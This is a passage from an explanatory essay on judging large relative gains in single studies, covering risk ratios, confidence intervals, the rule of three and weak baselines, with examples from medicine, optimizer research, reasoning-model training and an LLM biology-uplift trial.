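# Judging large relative gains reported in single studies

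## What a relative gain measures and how uncertain it is

A relative gain is a change in a rate, expressed as a share of the baseline rate. The baseline is the system, method or group that the study uses for comparison. A drug trial might report that a new medicine cuts heart attacks by 40%, and a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system might report that a new training method cuts a chatbot's harmful answers by 80%. Each percentage compares the baseline rate with the rate after the change, but it doesn't show how high either rate was or how many cases were measured. Readers need that information to judge how far to trust the percentage.

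Another problem with a single study is that nobody has repeated it yet. Its reported gain may be partly due to a weak baseline, a lucky run, the choice of which result to publish, or a lenient way of counting. All of these affect the same few numbers, so it helps to understand first how the relative gain depends on them.

### One pair of rates, several headlines

Suppose a system's accuracy on a test rises from 90% to 95%. The absolute difference, one rate minus the other, is 5 percentage points. Dividing those 5 points by the baseline accuracy of 90% gives a relative gain of 5.6%. But the error rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, so the developer can also report that it cut errors by 50%. All three figures are correct. The two relative figures differ only because the first is a share of the baseline accuracy and the second is a share of the baseline error rate.

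Medical results can also be stated in relative or absolute terms. Akl and colleagues give an example in *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, their 2011 review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Over three years, 10% of people who don't take an osteoporosis drug break a hip, compared with 5% of those who do. We can say that the drug halves the risk, lowers it by 5 percentage points, or prevents one hip fracture for every 20 people who take it.

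The rest of the arithmetic uses an invented example. A developer collects 400 of a chatbot's answers to risky test requests and finds that 12 are harmful, a rate of 3.0%. After retraining the chatbot, the developer collects another 400 answers and finds that 2 are harmful, a rate of 0.5%.

| Way of stating the result | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 3.0% − 0.5% | 2.5 percentage points |
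| Risk ratio (new rate divided by baseline rate) | 0.5% ÷ 3.0% | 0.17 |
| Relative reduction in harmful answers (one minus the risk ratio) | 1 − 0.17 | 83% |
| Relative gain in harmless answers | (99.5% − 97.0%) ÷ 97.0% | 2.6% |
| Answers needed to avoid one harmful answer | 1 ÷ 0.025 | 40 |

A press office will quote 83%, or perhaps "six times safer", which expresses the same ratio inverted, though a critic could quote 2.6% and be just as accurate.

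### The interval around 83%

The claimed 83% reduction is based on 14 harmful answers, 12 before the change and 2 after it. If the developer had collected another 400 answers from each version, the counts would probably have been a little different. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, given the method's assumptions. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions.

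For a ratio, the standard method works on the natural logarithm. Ratios are lopsided, since halving gives 0.5 and doubling gives 2, and these lie at unequal distances from 1. Their logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, lie at equal distances from zero. Logarithms also turn the division of two rates into a subtraction, and the variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances. (The variance is the square of the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance.)

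So the method needs the variance of the logarithm of each rate. Suppose x of n answers are harmful, which makes the rate p = x/n. The variance of that rate is p(1 − p)/n. A small shift in the rate moves its logarithm by the shift divided by p, and the variance of the logarithm is therefore p(1 − p)/n divided by p². This simplifies to 1/x − 1/n. Each version of the chatbot contributes one such term:

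standard error = √(1/2 − 1/400 + 1/12 − 1/400) = √0.578 = 0.76

The logarithm of the risk ratio is ln(2/12) = −1.79. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, and 1.96 × 0.76 = 1.49, so the interval on the logarithmic scale runs from −3.28 to −0.30. Undoing the logarithm gives risk ratios of 0.04 and 0.74. Subtracting each from one converts them to relative reductions, the form used in the headline, so the 95% interval for the true reduction runs from about 26% to 96%.

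The interval excludes zero, so the data favour some reduction, but they leave its size very uncertain. The interval runs from 26%, a modest improvement, to 96%, which is close to elimination, and a developer might well make different decisions in the two cases. The interval for the absolute difference is also wide, from roughly 0.7 to 4.3 points.

Most of the interval's width comes from the 2 harmful answers after the change, which account for 86% of the variance in the formula. The sample sizes of 400 hardly matter. When events are rare, precision depends mainly on the number of events, so even a study with a large sample can give an imprecise estimate. If the retrained chatbot had given 3 harmful answers instead of 2, the reported reduction would fall to 75%, and if it had given 1, the reduction would rise to 92%. Moving the baseline count by one shifts it only to 82% or 85%. With 4 harmful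 answers after the change, the developer could still report a 67% reduction, but the interval would run from a reduction of 89% to an increase of 2%, so the data would no longer rule out that the retraining had no effect.

More data narrow the interval, but slowly. If the developer had tested ten times as many answers and found the same rates, 120 of 4,000 against 20 of 4,000, the headline figure would still be 83% and the interval would run from 73% to 90%. Even this narrower interval covers only chance variation in the answers these two versions gave. It assumes that the answers are independent, and it leaves out variation between training runs.

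### When no failures appear

If the retrained chatbot instead gives no harmful answers in 400, the developer can report a 100% reduction. The formula above cannot be used here because it would divide by zero, but another calculation can replace it.

If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in 400 independent answers is (1 − p)^400, which falls to 5% when p is 0.746%. For samples larger than about 30, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same result, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and here it gives 3/400, or 0.75%. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer once in 133 tries could therefore have given none in this test. Against a baseline of 3.0%, that rate is a reduction of 75%, so the headline's "100%" is compatible with a true reduction of 75%, or somewhat less if the baseline's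 own uncertainty is included.

The rule also gives the number of answers required to support a claim. To show a reduction of at least 99% from a baseline of 3.0%, a developer must bring the upper limit down to 0.03%, which takes about 10,000 answers with no failures.

The 3 applies only at the 95% confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a general formula for zero events that works at other levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6, the upper limit for 400 clean answers rises to 1.15%, and the lower limit on the reduction falls to about 62%.

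The rule is used most in drug safety, and two warnings from that field also apply here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long, before taking reassurance from a count of zero. No formula can correct for a search that was too shallow to find anything. The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit as an estimate. Regulators tell companies to use the rule when assigning a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make the side effect look more common than it is. When no events are observed, the limit depends only on sample size, so 30 answers with no failures give an upper limit of 10%, however safe the system is.

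### Why small baselines make large ratios cheap

*Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* explains that a relative reduction alone does not show a patient how much they stand to gain, because a fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both reductions of 50%. The lower the baseline, the smaller the absolute change needed to reach a given percentage. To cut harmful answers by 83%, a developer must eliminate 100 of them if the baseline is 120 in 400, but only 10 if it is 12 in 400.

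*A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* compares the claim that mammography lowers the risk of death from breast cancer by 25% with the absolute reduction in the same data, which is one fewer death per 1,000 women. Together, the two figures imply a baseline risk of about 4 deaths per 1,000 women.

The possible size of a relative increase also depends on the starting score. A system that solves 50% of a set of tasks can at most double its score, because the scale ends at 100%, while one that solves 1% could improve a hundredfold. Quadrupling a score of 1% adds only 3 percentage points. Near the top of the scale, a small gain looks larger when reported as a cut in errors. Going from 99.0% to 99.5% accuracy halves the number of errors.

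Chance is also more likely to produce a large relative gain when the baseline is small. Suppose that a change has no effect, and that both versions of a chatbot have a true rate of harmful answers of 1%. In a test of 400 answers from each, the second version will show half as many harmful answers as the first, or fewer, in about one comparison in five. If the true rate is 10%, this will happen in about one comparison in a thousand. A large ratio can still be real, and some very large ones have held up when others repeated the work. But with samples of the same size, a halving from a baseline of 1% is much weaker evidence of an effect than a halving from 10%.

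### Ratio or difference

A result expressed as a ratio tends to carry over better to places with a different baseline than one expressed as an absolute difference. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* cites evidence from medicine that relative measures of effect are on average more consistent than absolute ones. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks in a high-risk group, for example, will often prevent about a quarter in a low-risk group too, though the number prevented differs greatly. This consistency is an average over many treatments, and whether it holds for chatbots still has to be tested.

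To use the ratio in a decision, we again need a baseline rate. Ordinary users make far fewer risky requests than testers do, so suppose that in daily use the old chatbot gives 3 harmful answers in 100,000, and that the risk ratio of 0.17 still holds. The retrained chatbot would then give about 0.5 in 100,000. A service that gives 10 million answers a day would go from 300 harmful answers to about 50, or 250 fewer. Suppose the retraining also makes the chatbot refuse 2% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The service would then refuse about 100,000 more harmless requests a day, or 400 for each harmful answer avoided.

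Whether fewer harmful answers justify more refusals depends on how bad the harmful answers are. Preventing instructions for a weapon might easily justify the extra refusals, while preventing rude language might barely justify them. Readers can't make this judgment from "harm down 83%, refusals up one point", because it gives the reduction in harm in relative terms and the increase in refusals in absolute terms. Cochrane's main argument against reporting relative figures alone is that only absolute values allow a fair comparison of benefit and harm.

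Relative figures are sometimes more useful than absolute ones. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, mention unemployment, where a rise of 18,000 people may sound more alarming than it should and the proportional change is more instructive. They also mention seatbelts. The absolute risk on any one journey is low, but the harm is severe and the remedy costs almost nothing, so a relative figure may be the right one to give people.

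*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomized trials, recommends giving both relative and absolute measures. But Farmer and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals' press releases, which found that only 55% of the releases comparing two groups included the base rates.

### How the format changes what readers believe

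Experiments in health communication suggest that most readers do not convert one figure into the other in their heads, which makes the choice of format more important.

The Cochrane review pooled 35 studies with 83 comparisons. Participants understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but they perceived the relative one as larger and found it more persuasive. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations of participants' ratings for perceived size (interval 0.03 to 0.79) and 0.66 for persuasiveness (interval 0.51 to 0.81), so the evidence is much firmer for persuasiveness. Health professionals were no more resistant to these effects than the public. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because none of the studies observed what people went on to do.

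Later work found effects in the same direction. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, collected 205 findings from 101 studies of lay readers, on this and other questions of presentation. They call the evidence strong that relative differences make a treatment seem more effective, and moderate to strong that they raise people's intention to act. However, their grading scheme can rate evidence as strong on the basis of two consistent findings of good credibility, and they had only two findings on perceived effectiveness. According to *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient information, the exaggeration appears particularly when the baseline risk is small, which is also when relative figures are easiest to inflate.

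In one older study that Farmer and colleagues describe, 57% of patients chose a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, compared with 15% when they read it in absolute terms. In another, 94% of doctors judged a new drug effective when they saw the relative figure, compared with 68% when they saw the equivalent absolute figure of 2 points.

Those experiments used hypothetical drugs, but Farmer and colleagues worked with the BBC on a real news story, published in March 2019, about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some visitors read that eating more mushrooms lowered the chance of impairment by 50%. Others read that 9 in 100 frequent eaters had a diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 of those who rarely ate them. The analysis covered 1,093 readers who followed a link to a survey. When readers of the relative version guessed the two absolute risks, their median answers were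 17 and 9 in 100, close to the truth. But individually, about 97% of them missed the true figures, and their guesses at the higher risk were off by 16 in 100 on average, compared with 6 in 100 for readers who had seen the absolute numbers and only had to remember them.

Part of that gap follows from the design, because remembering a number is easier than inferring one. But newspaper readers who get only the percentage also have to guess the rest. Readers found the two versions equally interesting. They also found them equally easy to understand, unless the survey had first asked them to estimate the risks. This removes a common excuse for leaving out the absolute figures. Readers of the absolute version had the opposite confusion. When asked for the relative reduction, they most often answered 10%, because they subtracted when they needed to divide.

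Readers can misinterpret a relative gain even when they know the baseline. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) gave 101 dentists in Rio de Janeiro a hypothetical scenario in which 4 of every 100 untreated patients with gum disease lose several teeth. Treatment spares 1 of these 4 patients, and treatment with antibiotics spares 2. Both groups of dentists saw the baseline, but one group saw the benefits as reductions of 25% and 50%. When asked how many patients in 100 would benefit, dentists in that group most often answered 25 and 50, although the correct answers were 1 and 2. Dentists who gave these answers mistook a share of the risk for a share of the patients. A reader makes the same mistake by taking "83% fewer harmful answers" to mean that 83 of every 100 answers used to be harmful and no longer are.

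In the relative group, 69% of the dentists grossly overestimated the benefit, putting it at 20 patients or more, compared with 45% in the group that saw absolute numbers. Many dentists in the second group counted every patient who kept their teeth as a success of the treatment, and answered 97 or 98. Contrary to the pattern in the reviews, the dentists who saw absolute numbers rated the treatment as more effective, and the two groups did not differ clearly in their willingness to recommend antibiotics. Format therefore affects judgement, but readers given absolute numbers can still misjudge a benefit if they do not ask what would have happened without the treatment.

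### A trial that turned on nine people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of this arithmetic. The experiment tested whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group, of 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of the three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

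Four of the 77 people with language models managed this (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The absolute difference is 1.4 points and the risk ratio is 0.79, so a careless journalist could have reported that AI makes novices 21% less likely to succeed. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about three quarters to more than a doubling. With two more successes in the language-model group, the 21% reduction would have been an 18% increase.

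Hong and colleagues used an interval method that suits small counts better than the logarithmic formula from the chatbot example, though that formula gives a similar interval, 0.22 to 2.83. Because the counts were small, they had also replaced the significance test they first registered, which relies on large counts, with an exact test before they learned who had been in which group.

The team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to succeed, so about 75 people in each group seemed enough for a 90% chance of detecting the gap. But the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the baseline success rate that occurred, the team put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at about 36%. (The odds are successes divided by failures, and at rates this low, doubling them nearly doubles the success rate.) The lack of a significant difference is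 therefore weak evidence that the groups' true success rates were the same.

The same absolute difference gives a larger ratio when the baseline is lower. In cell culture, the easier task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference of 13.5 percentage points and a ratio of about 1.25. Adding 13.5 points to the main outcome's 6.6% baseline would have roughly tripled it.

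Because the data were sparse, the team afterwards fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and its starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval. Its upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that the language models made no difference or lowered the success rate.

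Pooling gives this precision by assuming that success in one task carries information about the effect in another. This assumption reverses the direction of the main result. For the three central tasks, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the model's estimate is 1.32, because the group with language models did better in four of the five tasks and the model applies some of that advantage to the rest. Other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, the team turned to this analysis only after completion rates had come out low, so "1.4 times better" is less certain than a preregistered result with the same interval would be.

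The upper end is more useful for policy. Hong and colleagues conclude that average effects above about 2.6 times are unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them. They warn against treating this as a limit on what newer models, or the same models with better tools, could do.

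## What the gain is measured against

The 83% reduction in the chatbot example compares the retrained chatbot with the same chatbot before retraining. The comparison is accurate, but the baseline is easy to beat because nobody had tried any other way of making the old chatbot safer. Suppose a colleague adds one line to the old chatbot's standing instructions, telling it to decline requests that could help someone cause harm, and collects another 400 answers. Four of them are harmful, a rate of 1.0%.

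The one-line instruction therefore cuts harmful answers from 12 to 4, or by 67%. If the developer is choosing between the instruction and retraining, the advantage of retraining is the drop from 4 to 2, or 50%. The logarithmic formula gives a standard error of √(1/2 − 1/400 + 1/4 − 1/400) = 0.86, and the 95% interval runs from a 91% cut in harmful answers to a 2.7-fold rise, so the data do not show that retraining works better than the instruction. At the same rates, the developer would need about 2,400 answers from each version, six times as many, before the interval excluded "no difference".

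Ratios multiply, so we can split the headline into its parts:

2/12 = 4/12 × 2/4

The headline risk ratio of 0.17 is the product of 4/12, the effect of the instruction, and 2/4, the effect that retraining adds. A developer who never tests the instruction credits the retraining with both effects. The absolute figures change even more, because retraining avoids one harmful answer in every 40 compared with the old chatbot, but one in every 200 compared with the instruction.

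The developer could also combine the instruction with the retraining. This will be little better than retraining alone if both prevent the same harmful answers, but it could bring the number of harmful answers close to zero if they prevent different ones. To find out which is true, the developer would have to test the retrained chatbot with the instruction added.

A baseline is weak if it performs worse than a fair one would. Researchers can end up with a weak baseline by leaving out a trivial alternative, giving the baseline less tuning or computing power than the new method, choosing an outdated method, or running a good method incorrectly. When the baseline is a person, researchers can take away tools the person normally uses.

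### Weak baselines before language models

In 2009 Armstrong and colleagues surveyed a decade of search engine research on ranking documents. They found no evidence that the technology had improved, although many of the papers reported gains. They put much of the blame on weak baselines.

In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (December 2018), Lin checked two new papers that used neural networks for ranking. He carefully tuned an older method, which adds words from the top documents to the query and searches again, on the same test collection. The score was average precision, which rises towards 1 as relevant documents move up the list. In the first paper, the best neural model scored 0.297 and the paper's own version of the older method scored 0.287. Lin's tuned version also scored 0.297, so there was no longer a gain. The second paper did not include the older method.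 Its best neural model scored 0.272, while Lin's version scored 0.299. All of these scores were below the 0.333 achieved by the best entry in a 2004 competition on the same collection.

Lin thinks the main cause is that researchers put less effort into tuning the baseline, since every improvement to it makes their own method look less impressive. He attributes this to ordinary bias and doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct. He also warns against assuming that a new method would improve a strong baseline as much as a weak one. In search, gains over weak baselines often don't carry over to strong ones, and some techniques that help a weak system make a strong one worse.

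The largest count of weak baselines comes from physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed articles that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical programs. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard program, they judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline, 14 had used a strong one, and 2 were doubtful.

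McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules. The first is to compare programs at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard program can run faster if its user accepts a coarser answer, but many articles compared a fast, rough machine-learning solver with a standard program set to high precision. McGreivy and Hakim point out that under this method, a standard program set to low precision can appear orders of magnitude faster than the same program set to high precision. The second rule is to choose a standard program that is efficient for the equation in question, because an inefficient one can also be orders of magnitude slower.

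The two reviewers then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The stronger baseline ran at least 100 times faster than the article's own in nine of them, and beat the machine-learning solver in seven. The most cited article in the review was among the three where the solver was not beaten. These ten were mostly prominent articles on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field, and the reviewers relied on their expert judgement to grade all 76 articles. But they also noticed that articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a very large speed-up is a reason to check the baseline.

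### The optimizer study

The same problem affects the training of language models. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, after each batch of training text. Most developers use one called AdamW. Several teams have claimed that newer optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times faster, which would save a lot of money if it held for large models.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that AdamW had received less tuning than the newer optimizers compared with it. The most important optimizer setting that a researcher must choose before training is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. In one widely copied recipe, from the language model GPT-3, the peak learning rate is 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that changing this setting alone made AdamW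 nearly 2 times faster, as large a gain as had been reported for most of the new optimizers over it. Their best value for the smallest models was 0.008, about 13 times the GPT-3 value.

One study compared ten optimizers, including AdamW, and tuned each separately. The researchers started from settings close to those in the optimizer's original paper and varied one setting at a time over a fixed list of values. They kept a new value if it lowered the model's loss, its prediction error on text outside the training set, by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no change lowered the loss by that much. They repeated this tuning for six combinations of model size and amount of training text, with models of 0.13 to 0.5 billion parameters.

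A full search takes a lot of compute, so for six further combinations they tuned only the settings whose best value had changed with model size or amount of text. For models of 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best settings with a formula fitted to the earlier results. To check the formula, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

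To calculate a speed-up, they fitted a curve for each model size that relates AdamW's loss to the amount of training text D:

loss = α × D^(−B) + β

Here α, B and β are constants estimated from the AdamW runs. If a new optimizer reaches a certain loss with 10 billion words, and AdamW would need 14 billion according to the curve, the speed-up is 1.4.

No optimizer came near a speed-up of 2. The best speed-up was 1.4 for models of about 0.1 billion parameters, roughly 1.3 for the next sizes up, and only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A speed-up of 2 would save half the training text, while 1.4 saves 29% and 1.1 saves 9%. At 1.2 billion parameters, the lower loss brought no improvement on ten standard tests of language ability. Models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2%, and models trained with Muon, one of the leading new optimizers, averaged 67.0%.

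Still, some gain remained against the stronger baseline. On models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, optimizers that treat parameters as matrices consistently beat those that adjust each parameter separately, and their advantage grew with the amount of training text. Even a 9% saving would be worth having on an expensive training run if it lasted at that scale, but Wen and colleagues doubt that it does. From their fitted curves, they predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model of 7 billion parameters, although that is nearly six times larger than any model they trained.

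Wen and colleagues' account of the earlier claims shows how a weak baseline spreads. The team behind an optimizer called Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text. This made high learning rates unstable, so the best rate they could find was too low. They reported a twofold speed-up. Four later papers on other optimizers used similar baselines and reported the same gain. Five matching results are much weaker evidence if they share a flaw. By contrast, the team behind Soap searched for AdamW's best settings independently and claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times, and Wen and colleagues measured 1.2 to 1.3 times.

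They also found that using the same settings for every optimizer does not make a comparison fair. AdamW users commonly set weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, to 0.1, but an optimizer called Kron needed about 0.5 to beat AdamW. Researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and this can reverse the order of two optimizers, so the one that is ahead halfway through may finish behind.

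Not everyone accepts that the gain shrinks with size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speed-up of about 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW for models from 0.19 to 1.4 billion parameters. The results differ because this study used different rules for changing the settings as models grow, and under those rules Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, kept their advantage. If that is right, some of the drop to 1.1 came from settings that no longer suited the new optimizers, and it was the new methods that were tuned too little.

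Wen and colleagues' tables lend this some support. At 1.2 billion parameters and the smallest amount of text, the tables list 20 combinations of settings for AdamW, two for Muon and one for Soap. The researchers relied on their formula for the rest, but they had checked it at that size only for AdamW. It is therefore unclear whether the larger models gain 10% or 40%, but neither study supports a twofold speed-up.

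### A rival that ran with a fault

Faulty software can lead researchers to underestimate even a carefully tuned baseline. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found such a case in research on teaching language models mathematics. The standard approach is to train the model first on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), then let it attempt problems and reward correct answers (reinforcement learning). Several recent papers mixed the two stages and claimed better results.

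Many of those papers used a baseline affected by a fault in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software splits each batch of examples into pieces, computes an adjustment to the model from each piece, and adds the adjustments together. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed passed on only the adjustment from the first piece, so the remaining examples had no effect on the model. It did this without warning the user. Limozin and colleagues traced the fault to a change made in September 2024. They also found a smaller fault in another program, OpenRLHF, which gave each piece of a batch equal weight even when some contained far more text than others.

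The new mixed methods ran on software that does not use DeepSpeed, so the larger fault lowered only the baseline. Limozin and colleagues repaired the faults separately and then together. They trained each version three times and averaged its scores on six tests:

| Supervised fine-tuning stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both faults present | 48.3 |
| Weighting fault repaired | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fault repaired | 53.4 |
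| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| Separate software without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The close match between the last two rows is good evidence that the repairs were correct, because the separate program never had the DeepSpeed fault.

The corrected standard approach, with reinforcement learning added, averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, against 53.2 for the best published mixed method. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 43.7 against 21.5. Limozin and colleagues took most of the competing methods' scores from the original papers. They reran two of the mixed methods, once each because of the cost, and got lower scores than the published ones. The reruns may therefore understate those methods' performance, but the corrected standard approach also beats the higher published scores. On three tests outside mathematics, however, one mixed method leads by 62.5 to 59.9.

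Ordinary under-tuning of the baseline also inflated the gain. That leading method's paper trained its baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used, and with twice the batch size. Limozin and colleagues reran the baseline and found that the new method led it by 7.6 points with those settings, but by only 2.1 with the other papers' settings.

### Starting models with scores that were too low

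Many studies compare a model only with itself before training. That baseline can still be weak if researchers measure the starting model badly. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers that claimed to improve language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. Some of the methods used a single training example or random rewards. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below the one its developer or other evaluators had published. In several, even the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly.

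A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if the scoring program cannot find the answer in its reply. It can also reach its length limit before finishing, or do badly because the tester chose an unsuitable randomness setting. Training may then raise the score mainly by teaching the model to write answers in the expected format. A better prompt could do the same without training, as the one-line instruction does in the chatbot example.

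One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a mathematics model gained 21.4 percentage points on a set of 500 problems when trained with random rewards, and 28.8 points with correct rewards. It reported a starting score of about 49%, but other evaluations of the same model on the same problems gave about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain would be about 6 points with random rewards and about 14 with correct rewards.

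Those smaller gains assume that better testing would raise only the starting score, but it might raise the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not retest the trained models. They also concede that some official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which the papers had not always used. Their check therefore leaves the true gains unknown and does not show that they are zero. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, overstate the check when they describe it as an attempted replication that failed to find improvements. They make a more useful point about the cause when they note that researchers usually rescore the competing systems themselves.

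*Spurious Rewards* noted that its unusual rewards often failed to help models from other families. In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute such conflicting results to differences in how well each model already suits the task.

### Physicians without their usual resources

When people are the baseline, the researchers decide which people take part and what they may use. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compares physicians with a diagnostic system built at Microsoft. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a physician or an AI system reads a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system has one language model play a panel of five doctors with different roles. Its most accurate version,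 which used OpenAI's o3, diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly. The 21 physicians averaged 19.9%, so the system was 4.3 times as accurate. The "four times" in the paper's summary refers to a cheaper version that scored 80%.

Nori and colleagues did not allow the physicians to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They wanted to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability, and they explain that a search could have turned up the answer, since the original cases are online, and that some search engines display AI-written summaries. These are good reasons, but the 19.9% therefore describes physicians working from memory, which is not how they normally work.

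The choice of physicians also affects the comparison. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, who would often refer such cases to a specialist. The researchers acknowledge both limits, call the physician result a first approximation, and ask whether the proper comparison might be a whole hospital team. The best of the 21 physicians reached 41%, and using that score as the baseline would halve the ratio. Physicians with textbooks and a specialist to consult would presumably do better than 19.9%, but the study did not measure how much better.

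The study did include a simple alternative. With only a short prompt, plain o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases, so an off-the-shelf model accounts for nearly 59 of the 66 percentage points between the physicians and Microsoft's best version. The panel raised accuracy to 81.9%, but the gain over plain o3 was not statistically significant. Running several panels and combining their answers raised it to 85.5%. Some of that last gain may come from the extra computing, which researchers could check by giving plain o3 several attempts as well. The panel more clearly reduced the cost of testing. A single panel ordered tests worth an average of $4,735 per case, 40% less than plain o3. For a hospital that already has access to o3, the comparison with plain o3 is more useful than the comparison with physicians.

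### What a strong baseline costs

Researchers working on large models often lack the resources for such thorough comparisons. Few teams with one new optimizer could repeat the search that Wen and colleagues ran for ten, and Limozin and colleagues did not have the resources to rerun every rival. But much of the inflation in these cases came from omissions that would have taken little to correct.

Testing a simple alternative is usually the most informative comparison for the effort it takes. In the chatbot example, it requires one sentence and 400 more answers, with no training, and it lowers the contribution credited to the method from 83% to 50%. For a reasoning model, it means testing the starting model with a clear prompt and a scoring program that can read its answers.

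An equal tuning budget takes more computing. Researchers give both methods the same number of trial runs and the same amount of computing, and look for the best settings for each. If the developer tried ten versions of the retraining and kept the best, the colleague should be able to try ten wordings of the instruction, and both should then test their choice on new requests. Equal budgets are not perfectly fair, because ten runs can explore one sensitive setting more thoroughly than four. But researchers can get by with fewer runs if they concentrate on the settings that matter most. Wen and colleagues searched eight settings for AdamW and found that only four needed new values as the models or the amount of text grew. For Muon, only the learning rate did. A team that can do only a few extra runs should use them to tune the baseline's learning rate.

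When a method has several parts, researchers can find out which one produces the gain by removing one at a time and measuring the result again. This usually takes one extra run per part, or several if results vary between runs. The test can mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one then changes little. Testing the parts both separately and together shows the overlap. In the software study, repairing the weighting fault added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the DeepSpeed repair, so the two repairs overlapped very little.

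A team that can't do any of this can still report how many trial runs and how much computing the new method and the baseline each received. If the new method had 50 runs and the baseline had one, readers will know to discount the gain, although there is no formula for how much.

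## How much results vary when the study is run again

So far, the developer has retrained the chatbot only once. Training a language model involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and a different seed gives different choices. Suppose the developer retrains the chatbot four more times with the same data and settings but a new seed each time, and collects 400 answers from each new version. The five versions, including the original, give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 harmful answers.

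Across seeds, the method averages 6 harmful answers in 400, or 1.5%, a 50% reduction from the baseline of 3.0%. A single run would have shown a reduction between 17% and 83%, depending on the seed, so a developer who reports only the best seed overstates what the method usually does. The old chatbot with the colleague's one-line instruction gave 4 harmful answers in 400, fewer than the method's average, but there are too few harmful answers to tell which is really better.

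### What the usual error bar covers

Results can change for at least five reasons when somebody repeats a study.

| Source of variation | What changes in a repeat | In the usual error bar? |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Other requests or problems of the same kind | Yes, if the items are independent |
| Sampling of answers | The same model answers the same item differently | Yes |
| Training seed | The same method produces a different model | No |
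| Tuning choices | Someone picks another learning rate, prompt or test setting | No |
| Judge | Another person or program decides which answers are harmful | No |

The usual error bar for a rate p measured on n items comes from the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows what this includes. He treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. For a given model, each item has its own average score, and any single answer strays from that average by chance. The variance of the test score is then

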